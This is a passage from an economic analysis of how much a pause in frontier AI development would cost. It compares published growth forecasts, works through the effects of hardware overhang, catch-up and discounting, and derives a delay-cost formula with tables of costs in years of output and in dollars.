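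Some pauses would be less permissive. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a version that took shape in a 2023 debate, in which governments would ban models trained with more computing power than, for example, GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses would either remain legal or need a regulator's approval, as new drugs do in the United States. If every new use needed approval, a pause would also slow most of the changes in the table.

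The smaller growth forecasts mostly measure gains from existing models. The Anthropic researchers' estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year does too, and a pause on new models would postpone none of that growth. A fairly large growth forecast can therefore imply only a small loss from delay.

Other forecasts of small gains depend partly on progress that a pause might slow. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year. Chipmakers could sustain that rate during a pause, but they would have less reason to if AI companies bought fewer chips. Arnon expects AI's savings in labour costs to grow from 25 to 40 percent, and some of that increase could come from better software around existing models instead of new models.

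Slow adoption can reduce the loss from a short pause. Suppose a firm can reorganise one department a year around AI, and existing models could help ten of its departments. A year without new models costs the firm little, because it still has years of work to do with the old ones. But if the firm always installs a new model five years after its release, a one-year delay in the release also delays installation by a year, and the firm loses a full year's gain five years later.

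A pause could also make more computing power available to customers. According to 2026 accounts cited by Gan, at least 73 percent of one leading laboratory's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the laboratory could run existing models on some of the chips devoted to those uses, it could serve more people or charge less.

### Growth from models not yet built

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts Acemoglu's near-term estimates with models of extensive automation. The two approaches also concern different technology. Explosive growth requires machines that can do nearly all work. No such machines exist, so a pause would postpone almost all of that growth.

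Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 fall in between, and their inputs allow a rough calculation. By their figures, AI in mid-2026 could affect 14 percent of the economy's work and made that work up to 57 percent more productive. The calculation is for a pause that holds AI at those limits while businesses use it as heavily as in each scenario.

| Scenario for 2030 | TFP gain as AI improves | TFP gain with AI held at its mid-2026 level | Share of the gain postponed |
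|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 0.5% | About 30% |
| Substantial | 3.1% | 1.5% | About half |
| Extreme | 13.4% | 2.3% | About five sixths |

The calculation may understate what a pause postpones, because businesses would probably use weaker models less. It may also overstate it, because fine-tuning and better harnesses would let the same models do more.

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, and Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, have argued over how much growth would remain during a pause. Barnett observes that many supporters of a pause call themselves pro-growth and make an exception only for AI. He thinks this position will become less credible as AI's share of growth rises. If AI that can replace workers raises growth from 3 to 30 percent, it accounts for 27 of the 30 percentage points. Stopping AI would then mean stopping most technical progress,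 much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have held back most other technologies.

McCluskey replies that growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level. He thinks current models are intelligent enough to do a fair amount of manual work, once companies have chosen which robots to mass-produce and trained them for particular jobs. Even with a pause by 2027, he expects robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030.

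Barnett is confident that this won't happen, with or without a pause, though he might accept a weaker version of the prediction. He adds that many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which would make robots more expensive to develop. Robotics is short of data more than computing power, but developers generate much of the data they use in simulations that need a lot of computing power.

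McCluskey's figure of 5 percent growth is possible but hard to reach. About 38 percent of American workers have jobs that are not mainly cognitive, so a tenth of manual labour is nearly 4 percent of all work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, robots would raise output by about 8 percent if they did this work for free, and by a little over 2 percent if they halved its cost. Spread over three years, that would add 2.6 or 0.75 percentage points to annual growth. Recent American growth has been 2.4 percent, so robots alone would bring it to 5 percent only if they cost almost nothing. If they halved the cost of the work, reaching 5 percent would also require the full 1.8 points that Anthropic's researchers estimated for existing models.

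The comparison with electricity depends on the date of the pause. A pause in 1880 would have come before Edison's first power station, but one in 1900 would probably still have let factories reorganise around the electric motors they could already buy. Existing AI models are closer to the electrical technology of 1900 for office work, and perhaps closer to that of 1880 for physical work.

Barnett and McCluskey could also both be right. If growth would be 30 percent without a pause and 5 percent with one, the pause would cause a huge loss even though 5 percent is excellent by historical standards.

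### Why the delay can be shorter than the pause

As in Gan's model, a laboratory that keeps buying chips during a pause can recover some of the lost time afterwards. AI researchers call this build-up of chips a hardware overhang. The laboratory can also use the pause to collect data.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips in its first year, 200,000 in its second and 300,000 in its third. Its next generation of models needs 300,000 chip-years of computing, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. Without a pause, the laboratory finishes at the end of the second year. If a pause stops it from developing models during the first year but it keeps buying chips, it does two thirds of the work in the second year and the rest in the first four months of the third. The 12-month pause delays the models by only four months.

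Catch-up is weaker if extra chips bring diminishing returns. If research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the same pause delays the models by about seven months.

Better methods could also reduce the amount of computing AI needs. Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, it would fall by 60 percent over a 12-month pause. But researchers need computing to test new methods, so a strict pause would slow this progress too.

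Regulators could also prevent catch-up, since a sudden jump in AI's abilities might be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines one policy in which a laboratory resumes at its original pace after a year's pause and uses its extra chips for safety research and customers. Every new capability then arrives a full year late.

Catch-up after a pause has been rare in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft since the pause began.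 Record speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

Nuclear power is a reason for the same caution. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would make new reactors about ten times cheaper, bringing costs back to their 1960s level. They don't expect costs to fall a millionfold, to the level they would have reached by now if the 1960s trend had continued.

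This is good evidence against assuming full catch-up, but weaker evidence against partial catch-up. Few technologies have had a clear pause imposed from outside and later lifted completely, so there have been few chances to observe catch-up. A technology that recovered half of its lost time might not stand out on a graph. AI also depends more directly than most technologies on an input that companies can stockpile.

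### Why the delay can be longer

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare, and some could make the delay longer than the pause itself. Investors may move their money elsewhere because they doubt a ban will end on time. AI companies are also among the main buyers of advanced chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve them during a pause.

The laboratory in the earlier example shows how much investment matters.

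| What happens in the first year | Chips in use in later years | Models finished | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 200,000 | Month 24 | None |
| Pause, with chip purchases continuing | 200,000, then 300,000 | Month 28 | 4 months |
| Pause, with no purchases that year | 100,000, then 200,000 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Pause, after which purchases never resume | 100,000 every year | Month 48 | 24 months |

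Slowing the growth of computing, without stopping it, could still have a large effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the finding that the length of software task AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every seven months. Its model implies that if computing grew half as fast, each doubling would take fourteen months. Going from 8-hour to 160-hour tasks takes a little over four doublings, so it would take about 60 months instead of 30. If investors remained cautious after a pause and halved the growth of computing, they would add two and a half years to the delay.

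The study's own forecast is based on OpenAI's expectation that its spending on computing will grow more slowly, not on a pause. In that forecast, AI able to do month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The model excludes rapid self-improvement through better software, which would make computing less of a constraint.

Lost skills would probably matter less than lost investment. If a quarter of a laboratory's researchers left during a pause and the laboratory replaced them steadily over the next two years, it would be missing an eighth of its researchers on average and would lose about three months of work. New researchers also take time to train, and AI Impacts expects talent to return more slowly than money.

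The largest risk is that a temporary pause never ends. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, then made the suspension part of a plan to close all its reactors. By contrast, scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research within about a year, though they replaced it with strict guidelines. Barnett argued in 2023 that governments would tend to extend an AI pause because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

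That range is a personal judgement, and it covers any legal restrictions, not only those that begin as a short pause. But even a small chance of a very long pause greatly raises the expected length. If a one-year pause has a 90 percent chance of ending on time and a 10 percent chance of lasting eleven years, its expected length is two years.

Barnett also argues that a very long pause would be hard to maintain. Any country that broke the agreement could become extremely rich. Even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, price declines at the past rate could bring them back to their old price within a decade.

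### Whether the economy ever makes up the loss

A delay may reduce output only for a time, or it may leave the economy smaller than it would otherwise have been for as long as it keeps growing. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Ord, Forethought, 2024) describes the usual economic view, which is that if all progress from some point on came a year earlier, people would be better off in every later year. On the same view, a year's delay would leave them worse off in every later year.

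If an economy that grows by 3 percent a year misses one year of growth and then returns to that rate, it remains about 2.9 percent smaller than it would have been. If it starts out producing 100 units a year, the shortfall is 3 units in the first year and almost 13 in the fiftieth.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, argued in 2014 that economic growth can't continue forever. He uses Robin Hanson's calculation that if the economy grew at 1 percent of its current rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as all of modern society. Growth must therefore level off long before humanity's history is over. After that, an economy that developed a year late is no poorer than one that developed on time. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the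 19th century much better, but Christiano thinks later events would have been the same, only a hundred years earlier.

Suppose output would rise from 100 to 200 units a year in ten equal steps and then stay there. A one-year delay reduces output by 10 units in each of the ten years and by nothing afterwards, a total loss of 100 units. Ord gives another way to calculate the loss if the future ends on a fixed date. The delay adds a year at today's output and removes a year at the final output, which is again a loss of 100 units. If progress brings the end closer, for example by using up a resource, a delay postpones the end too, and the economy doesn't lose that final year.

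Christiano's argument is about the very distant future. He accepts that the usual case for progress is correct, and even decisive, for people living in the next hundred years and perhaps the next five hundred. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues mostly that billions of people alive today would gain from faster medical progress, greater prosperity and new products. The two disagree about how much the distant future should count, but neither gives a reason to ignore output lost during this century.

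The levelling-off could come much sooner if growth is explosive. At 3 percent a year, output takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold, but at 30 percent it takes less than 18. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that land would allow roughly a hundredfold increase without any gains in efficiency. If growth stopped there, a one-year delay would leave output almost a quarter lower for most of two decades, and then the shortfall would disappear. Using land and energy more efficiently would raise this limit and make the shortfall last longer.

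## What one year of delay costs under each forecast

If the economic gain from AI eventually stops growing, the cost of a delay depends only on the length of the delay and the final size of the gain. If AI makes an economy 10 percent larger than it would otherwise be, getting AI a year late costs a tenth of one year's output. None of the forecasters worked out this cost. The formula and the costs that follow are new calculations based on their forecasts.

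### The cost of a gain that arrives late

Call output without AI's gain the baseline. The baseline can keep growing, so measure each year's output as a multiple of that year's baseline. With AI's gain, the multiple rises from 1 to some final value M and stays there. A delay of d years then costs

cost = d × (M − 1)

in years of baseline output.

This follows from a graph with years along the bottom and the output multiple up the side. A line starts at 1, climbs and levels off at M. The delay moves the whole line d years to the right without changing its shape, and the area between the old line and the new one is the lost output. That area is made up of thin horizontal strips, one for each level of output. Every strip is d years long because the economy reaches each level d years later. Together the strips are M − 1 high, so the area is d × (M − 1).

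The loss from a delay doesn't depend on how fast AI's gain grows or what path it follows. In the table, a one-year delay loses 10 percent of a year's output whether the gain reaches 10 percent gradually or all at once.

| Year | Gradual gain | One year late | Loss | Sudden gain | One year late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
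| 3 | 9% | 5% | 4% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Total | | | 10% | | | 10% |

A one-year delay therefore costs one year of the finished gain. Cunningham records that Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise annual world output by almost $7 trillion, so on that forecast a one-year delay would cost that much. MIT Sloan quotes a much larger estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey, $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. If McKinsey means a lasting addition to annual output, a one-year delay would cost that amount.

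All these costs are for a delay to the whole gain from AI. If a pause delayed only half of the gain, the cost would halve. The delay d is how late the gains arrive, which can differ from the length of the pause. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause would delay them by about five months, so d would be about 5/12 of a year.

### The forecasts on a common footing

To compare the forecasts, suppose that each one's extra growth lasts ten years and that growth then returns to a baseline of 2 percent a year. If g is the growth rate with AI,

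M = [(1 + g) ÷ 1.02]¹⁰

If AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, g is 3.5 percent and M is 1.16. Acemoglu's forecast needs no conversion because it is already a GDP gain. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent, so M is about 1.01 to 1.02.

The 2 percent baseline is close to official forecasts. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that the IMF expects American growth of 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027. That forecast includes the current boom in AI investment, so growth without AI would probably be a little lower. Using a 2.3 percent baseline would make little difference, since ten years of 30 percent growth would give an M of 11.0 instead of 11.3.

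Converting the costs to dollars requires a figure for current output. US output was $31.1 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*. Growth over the next four quarters brings it to about $32 trillion at 2025 prices, based on BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) and *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126 trillion in 2026.

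| Growth for ten years | M | Cost of one year's delay, in years of output | Cost to the US | Cost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: GDP about 1% higher in total | 1.01 | 0.01 | $0.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Cowen: 0.5 extra points | 1.05 | 0.05 | $1.6 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs: 1.5 extra points | 1.16 | 0.16 | $5 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Moll and Imas: 4.5% in total | 1.27 | 0.27 | $9 trillion | $35 trillion |
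| 5 extra points | 1.61 | 0.61 | $20 trillion | $78 trillion |
| Amodei, low end: 10% in total | 2.1 | 1.1 | $36 trillion | $142 trillion |
| Amodei, high end: 15% in total | 3.3 | 2.3 | $74 trillion | $293 trillion |
| Korinek and Suh: 18% in total | 4.3 | 3.3 | $105 trillion | $416 trillion |
| Explosive growth: 30% in total | 11.3 | 10.3 | $330 trillion | $1,300 trillion |

A one-year delay would lose about four days of output under Acemoglu's forecast, about eight weeks under Goldman's, and ten years under explosive growth.

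The results in the rows with growth above 10 percent depend heavily on the assumption that this growth lasts ten years. Amodei did not say it would last a decade, and growth in GATE's economy only reaches 30 percent a year in 2035. But if growth did run at 10 to 15 percent for a decade, each year of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain could cost more than a year of American output.

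The world column applies each forecast to every country, although several of the forecasts cover only the United States. Goldman's own world figure of almost $7 trillion is about a third of the $20 trillion in the table, because its economists expected much smaller gains in other countries. The column also uses the IMF's figure for world output at market exchange rates, $126 trillion. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises world output to $223 trillion, which would increase the costs in the column by about three quarters.

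The dollar figures use today's output, though most of the losses would come later, when the baseline economy is larger. This amounts to discounting future output at 2 percent a year. With no discounting, the loss in the last row would be about 12 years of today's output instead of 10.3. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a loss 15 years away would be about a third smaller than in the table.

AI Frontiers puts the gap between the lowest and highest growth forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. This much-quoted figure is the loss from never getting the faster growth. It is roughly the extra output the United States would produce from 2026 through 2035 if output started at $32 trillion and grew at 30 percent a year instead of 2 percent. If the faster growth came one year late, the loss over the same period would be about $290 trillion.

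### Anthropic's scenarios in dollars

Anthropic gives American GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices, under the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues modelled. The figures imply that GDP would be about $33.5 trillion without the gain from AI.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Cost of one year's delay if the gain stops there | Cost if the gain grows for one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
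| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | $11 trillion | $17 trillion |

In the extreme scenario, the gain is unlikely to stop in 2030, because the economy would then be growing by 15.4 percent a year. One more year at that rate would raise M from 1.32 to 1.51 and increase the cost by more than half. The cost in that scenario is therefore at least $11 trillion, unless growth ends abruptly.

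If a pause held AI at its mid-2026 level, the costs for a gain that stops in 2030 would fall to about $0.2 trillion, $1.4 trillion and $9 trillion, based on the rough shares worked out earlier.

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. A one-year delay would cost $2.9 trillion at the median, and between $1 trillion and $6.4 trillion for the middle half. Most respondents have no special knowledge of AI, so the survey is better evidence of what people expect than of what will happen. The median cost implied by their expectations is about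 ten times the cost implied by Acemoglu's forecast.

### Why the costs differ by more than the growth rates

Growth of 30 percent is 28 points above the baseline, about 19 times Goldman's 1.5 points, but the loss from a year's delay is about 66 times as large because growth compounds. Without compounding, 28 extra points a year would add up to 280 percent after ten years, and a year's delay would lose 2.8 years of output. With compounding, it loses 10.3 years. Compounding raises Goldman's figure only from 0.15 to 0.16 years.

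When growth is fast, small changes in its rate greatly affect how much output a delay would lose. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, growth under transformative AI could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20 to 30 percent a year. A one-year delay would lose 10.3 years of output if the economy grew at 30 percent for a decade, and 4.1 years if it grew at 20 percent.

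The number of years matters even more.

| Years that faster growth lasts | Cost with 1.5 extra points | Cost with 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 years of output | 2.4 years of output |
| 10 | 0.16 | 10.3 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 37 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 127 |

If the boom lasts 20 years instead of 10, the cost roughly doubles in the middle column and grows twelvefold in the right-hand column. Estimating the cost of a delay under explosive growth therefore requires an assumption about when that growth would end, and few of the forecasts include one.

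### If the faster growth never ends

If AI raises the growth rate for good, output never levels off and there is no final M. A delay then leaves output lower by a fixed fraction for ever:

shortfall = 1 − [(1 + b) ÷ (1 + g)]^d

where b is the baseline growth rate. After a one-year delay, an economy that could have grown by 30 percent has 102 units instead of 130, or about 22 percent less, and the gap stays at 22 percent.

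The amount lost each year still grows with output. The last three columns show the total undiscounted losses, measured in years of today's output.

| Growth with AI | Permanent shortfall | Lost in 10 years | Lost in 20 years | Lost in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 7% | 4.7% | 0.69 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 22% | 12 | 176 | 2,400 |

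The top row fits Cowen better than his row in the earlier table, because he expects the extra half point to continue beyond ten years. Over thirty years, the delay costs about four times as much as it would if his extra growth stopped after a decade.

The 30 percent growth in the bottom row would probably slow long before thirty years had passed. By then, output would be about 2,600 times as large as today, far beyond the hundredfold increase in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for land. If growth did slow, the formula for a gain that levels off would apply again.

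For an endless gain, the total is finite only if future output counts for less than present output. With a discount rate r, a one-year delay costs

(g − b) ÷ (r − g)

years of today's output, as long as r is higher than g. At 3.5 percent growth, the cost is 0.4 years with a discount rate of 7 percent, 1 year at 5 percent and 3 years at 4 percent. At 30 percent growth, no ordinary discount rate gives a finite total.

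But interest rates would probably rise with growth. In slides for a Bank of England talk, Korinek gives the interest rate in an economy run by machines as output per unit of capital minus depreciation. In the simplest model of machine workers, 30 percent growth requires output of 1.4 per unit of capital, so with depreciation of 5 percent the interest rate is 135 percent. At that rate, a dollar next year is worth 43 cents today, and the present value of the endless 22 percent shortfall is about 0.27 years of output.

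The interest-rate formula that Chow and colleagues used gives a very different answer. With impatience of 1 percent and the same willingness to shift spending as before, the interest rate is always one point above the growth rate. A one-year delay then costs 28 years of output at 30 percent growth and 1.5 years at 3.5 percent. Because the choice among reasonable-looking discount rates can change the total about a hundredfold, the permanent shortfall of 22 percent describes the 30 percent case better than any total does.

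### If an extra dollar matters less to richer people

The loss from a one-year delay is as large as ten years of output because it is measured in years of baseline output, and by the end of the boom the economy is 11.3 times as large as the baseline. Measured in the larger economy's output, the loss is 0.91 years. The loss from a one-year delay is never more than one year of output at the level the economy eventually reaches.

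Much of the lost output would therefore have gone to people who were already far richer than people are now. Most economists assume that an extra $1,000 does more for someone who earns $20,000 than for someone who earns $200,000. A common rule is that each doubling of income halves the value of an extra dollar.

In the graph with the horizontal strips, each strip now counts for less the higher it lies. A strip at twice the baseline has half the weight of one at the bottom, and a strip at ten times the baseline has a tenth. Adding up the weighted strips gives

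adjusted cost = d × ln M

where ln is the natural logarithm. Some economists think the value of a dollar falls faster than this. If it falls with the square of income, so that it matters a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the cost is d × (1 − 1/M).

| Growth for ten years | Lost output | Adjusted in proportion to income | Adjusted by the square of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: GDP about 1% higher in total | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
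| 1.5 extra points | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 5 extra points | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 30% in total | 10.3 | 2.4 | 0.91 |

The adjustment hardly changes the cost under the small forecasts, because people in those economies never become much richer than they would in the baseline. It cuts the cost in the explosive case by about three quarters. Without the adjustment, the highest cost is about 1,000 times the lowest. The ratio falls to about 240 with the logarithm and about 90 with the square. The logarithm cancels the compounding, so the costs are again roughly proportional to the extra growth.

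The adjusted figures measure how much the loss matters to people, so they shouldn't be converted back into dollars of lost GDP. They also assume that AI raises everyone's income by the same percentage, but in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, total income from labour in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. A delay would cost people who live on wages almost nothing on average. Office workers and professionals would be better off with a delay, because AI cuts their combined pay by 31 percent.

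If the owners of capital are already richer than average, the logarithm of M overstates how much a delay matters, because the lost dollars would mostly have gone to people who needed them least. Governments could change this by redistributing income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent ahead.

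### Averaging over the forecasts

Someone who is unsure which forecast is right can multiply each cost by the chance of that forecast and add up the results. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that Acemoglu is right and a 5 percent chance of ten years of 30 percent growth. The expected cost of a year's delay is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 10.3 = 0.52

years of output, or about $17 trillion for the United States. The unlikely explosive case contributes more than fifty times as much to this total as the likely small one.

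| Chance of explosive growth | Expected cost, in years of output | With the logarithmic adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 0.49 |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of explosive growth would be enough for it to contribute as much to the expected loss as Acemoglu's forecast. With the logarithmic adjustment, the chance would have to be about one in 240. A pause would widen the gap between the two forecasts' losses, because it would postpone nearly all the explosive growth but only part of the gain Acemoglu predicts.

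The explosive case matters less if the alternative is a moderate forecast of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth rather than Acemoglu's figure. The 5 percent chance of explosive growth then contributes 0.52 years of output to the expected loss, and the other 95 percent contributes 0.15. With the logarithmic adjustment, the moderate forecast contributes slightly more than the explosive one, 0.14 years against 0.12.

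Averaging the growth rates first understates the expected cost of a delay. A 5 percent chance of 28 extra points and a 95 percent chance of about 0.1 points average out at 1.5 points, the same as Goldman's forecast. Using that average in the formula gives a cost of 0.16 years, less than a third of the correct 0.52, because compounding makes the cost rise more than proportionally with the growth rate. For the same reason, the expected cost can't be calculated from a survey's median growth forecast, which doesn't show how much higher the highest forecasts are.

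By this calculation, even if Acemoglu's forecast had a 95 percent chance of being right, the small chance of explosive growth would still make the expected cost of delay significant. Estimating that chance is therefore more useful than choosing between 0.07 and 0.7 points.

The $17 trillion figure is an average, not a forecast. In this example, a year's delay costs about $0.3 trillion 19 times out of 20, and $330 trillion otherwise. AI Frontiers advises governments not to average the extremes, which is sound advice for budgets, because a treasury that borrowed against 1.5 points of extra growth would be wrong in both cases. But a government has to decide whether to pause before anyone knows which forecast is right, and an average is a reasonable way to compare the options.

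The result is only as reliable as the probability used, though, and most published probabilities are for other events. Davidson's estimate of just over 10 percent is for explosive growth at any time this century. The probability in the table should be the chance that growth reaches 30 percent, stays there for ten years and would have come later because of the pause, which must be lower. Nobody has good evidence for choosing 1 percent over 5 percent, yet the expected cost is almost five times as high at 5 percent. Unlikely disasters can dominate an average just as easily as an unlikely boom, so anyone who counts a 5 percent chance of explosive growth as a reason against a pause must also count small chances of catastrophe, and the costs here include only output.

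## Published estimates of the cost of delay or restraint

Only a few authors have estimated the cost of restraint itself. Some measured it in lost output, and others in the value of AI services, company revenue or share prices.

### AI as a tool or as an agent

The fullest attempt comes from the research organisation RAND, where Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compared two versions of an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps human researchers but never works by itself. In Agent World, AI agents do people's jobs without supervision, both in research and in production. Output in Agent World is

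output = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ω × N)]^0.65

K is capital, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace. The equation for Tool World is the same, but with N set to zero.

If agents did as much work as all human workers together, output would rise by 57 percent at once, because 2^0.65 is 1.57. Output would double once capital had also doubled. Part of the extra output would then pay for more computing power to run more agents. The agents would also do research, which would raise productivity (A).

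Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. Its output in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large on average, but much of that comes from a few runs in which its output is several orders of magnitude larger. A single run with 1,000 times the output raises the average ratio across 1,000 runs by about one. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output would be about 1.65 times as large. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because it has few agents and they are inefficient.

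Three inputs explain most of the difference between runs: how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, how much of GDP goes into computing, and how productive agents are at research. Sytsma varies the number of agents per unit of computing power a thousandfold. Investment in computing ranges from 0.3 percent of GDP, roughly the 2025 level, to 10 percent, which Sytsma compares to a wartime effort. Each agent is assumed to do as much research as between one and 20 people. Sytsma calls the figures for agents "highly speculative" and those for how agents multiply "pure speculation". Inputs with wider ranges also tend to look more important, so the ranking partly reflects the ranges Sytsma chose.

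### When nine in ten researchers are AI

Growth is fastest in the runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers. Sytsma gives three different figures for how much faster these economies are growing than Tool World by 2045: more than 15 percentage points a year, at least 25, and more than 30. Economies where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers gain little. Sytsma concludes that partial use of AI in research may capture only a fraction of the benefit.

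Some of this apparent threshold comes from measuring AI's role as a share. If agents are 10 percent of researchers, there is one agent for every nine people. At 50 percent there is one agent per person, and at 90 percent there are nine agents per person. If agents and people are equally productive, going from 10 to 50 percent raises total research effort by 80 percent, while going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies it by five. The top group also has no upper limit, so it includes economies with thousands of agents per human researcher.

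The same computing power also runs the AI agents that work in production, so an economy with mostly AI researchers usually has a huge AI workforce in production too. The comparison therefore can't show how much of that economy's growth comes from research.

### What the RAND comparison assumes

Sytsma assumes that developers have made agents safe and that businesses deploy them without disruption or political resistance. In the model, agents can replace people in every kind of work, so no human task remains a bottleneck, and there is no explicit limit on electricity. Sytsma acknowledges that these assumptions make Agent World an upper bound.

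The growth estimate for Tool World, on the other hand, is probably too low. AI tools in the model make researchers 10 to 90 percent more productive but don't directly help other workers, such as accountants or programmers, so they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the AI models of 2025, used mostly as tools, could add 1.8 points a year for a decade. If tools add even half that much, keeping AI as a tool costs less than Sytsma's comparison suggests.

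### The value of getting agents a year earlier

Sytsma also estimated the value of bringing forward the "takeoff year", when agents first become able to multiply on their own. This is closer to the cost of a pause, because agents arrive in both cases. The table gives the value of takeoff coming one year earlier, measured in years of 2025 output.

| Discount rate | Low (5th percentile) | Median | High (95th percentile) |
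|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

These figures overstate the cost of delaying AI because they include ordinary growth. Sytsma subtracts each year's output from the next year's, starting at the takeoff, and adds up the differences, rather than rerunning the model with an earlier takeoff. At a discount rate of 8 percent, this method would give a cost of about 0.2 years of output even for an economy that grew by 2 percent a year with no agents. Excluding ordinary growth lowers the median from 0.6 to about 0.4 years of output.

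The lower figure agrees with the formula d × (M − 1). At the median growth rates, M is 1.65, so a one-year delay costs 0.65 years of output. Discounting at 8 percent reduces that to a little under 0.4 years.

Sytsma estimates that going without agents entirely until 2045 would cost 1.2 to 2.8 years of output, depending on how much a government dislikes risk. The paper then divides 1.2 years by the value of a month, 5 percent of a year's output, and concludes that a delay of about 24 months would cost as much as having no agents before 2045. This can't be right, since an economy that gets agents two years late still has them for most of the period. The 1.2 years applies to an extremely cautious government, which gives most weight to the runs where agents add little, whereas the 5 percent comes from the median run and includes ordinary growth.

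### What a laboratory's customers lose

Gan measures a narrower loss, the services that customers give up when a frontier laboratory slows down to do safety research. Each month's services are worth

√(quality × computing power that serves customers)

Value grows with the square root of computing power, so customers who get a quarter of the computing power get half the value. Quality rises tenfold between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts.

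In the policies Gan examines, the laboratory first gives all its computing power to safety research, so customers get nothing. It then follows its original development path, starting late. The delay means that development takes a smaller share of the laboratory's computing power, which doubles every six months. After a year the laboratory has four times as much, so development that would have taken half of its computing power at the start takes an eighth.

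The laboratory can use the computing it no longer needs for development to serve customers or do more safety research. If it kept half its computing on development instead, it would recover some of the lost time.

| | Strict policy | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent only on safety research | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Computing for development afterwards | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Computing for safety research afterwards | 87.5% | 40.1% |
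| Computing for customers afterwards | None | 38.9% |
| Service value lost over two years | All | About half |
| Service value lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |

The strict policy is for a regulator who fears that safety research may be less productive than Gan assumes in the central case. Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months, until development is complete.

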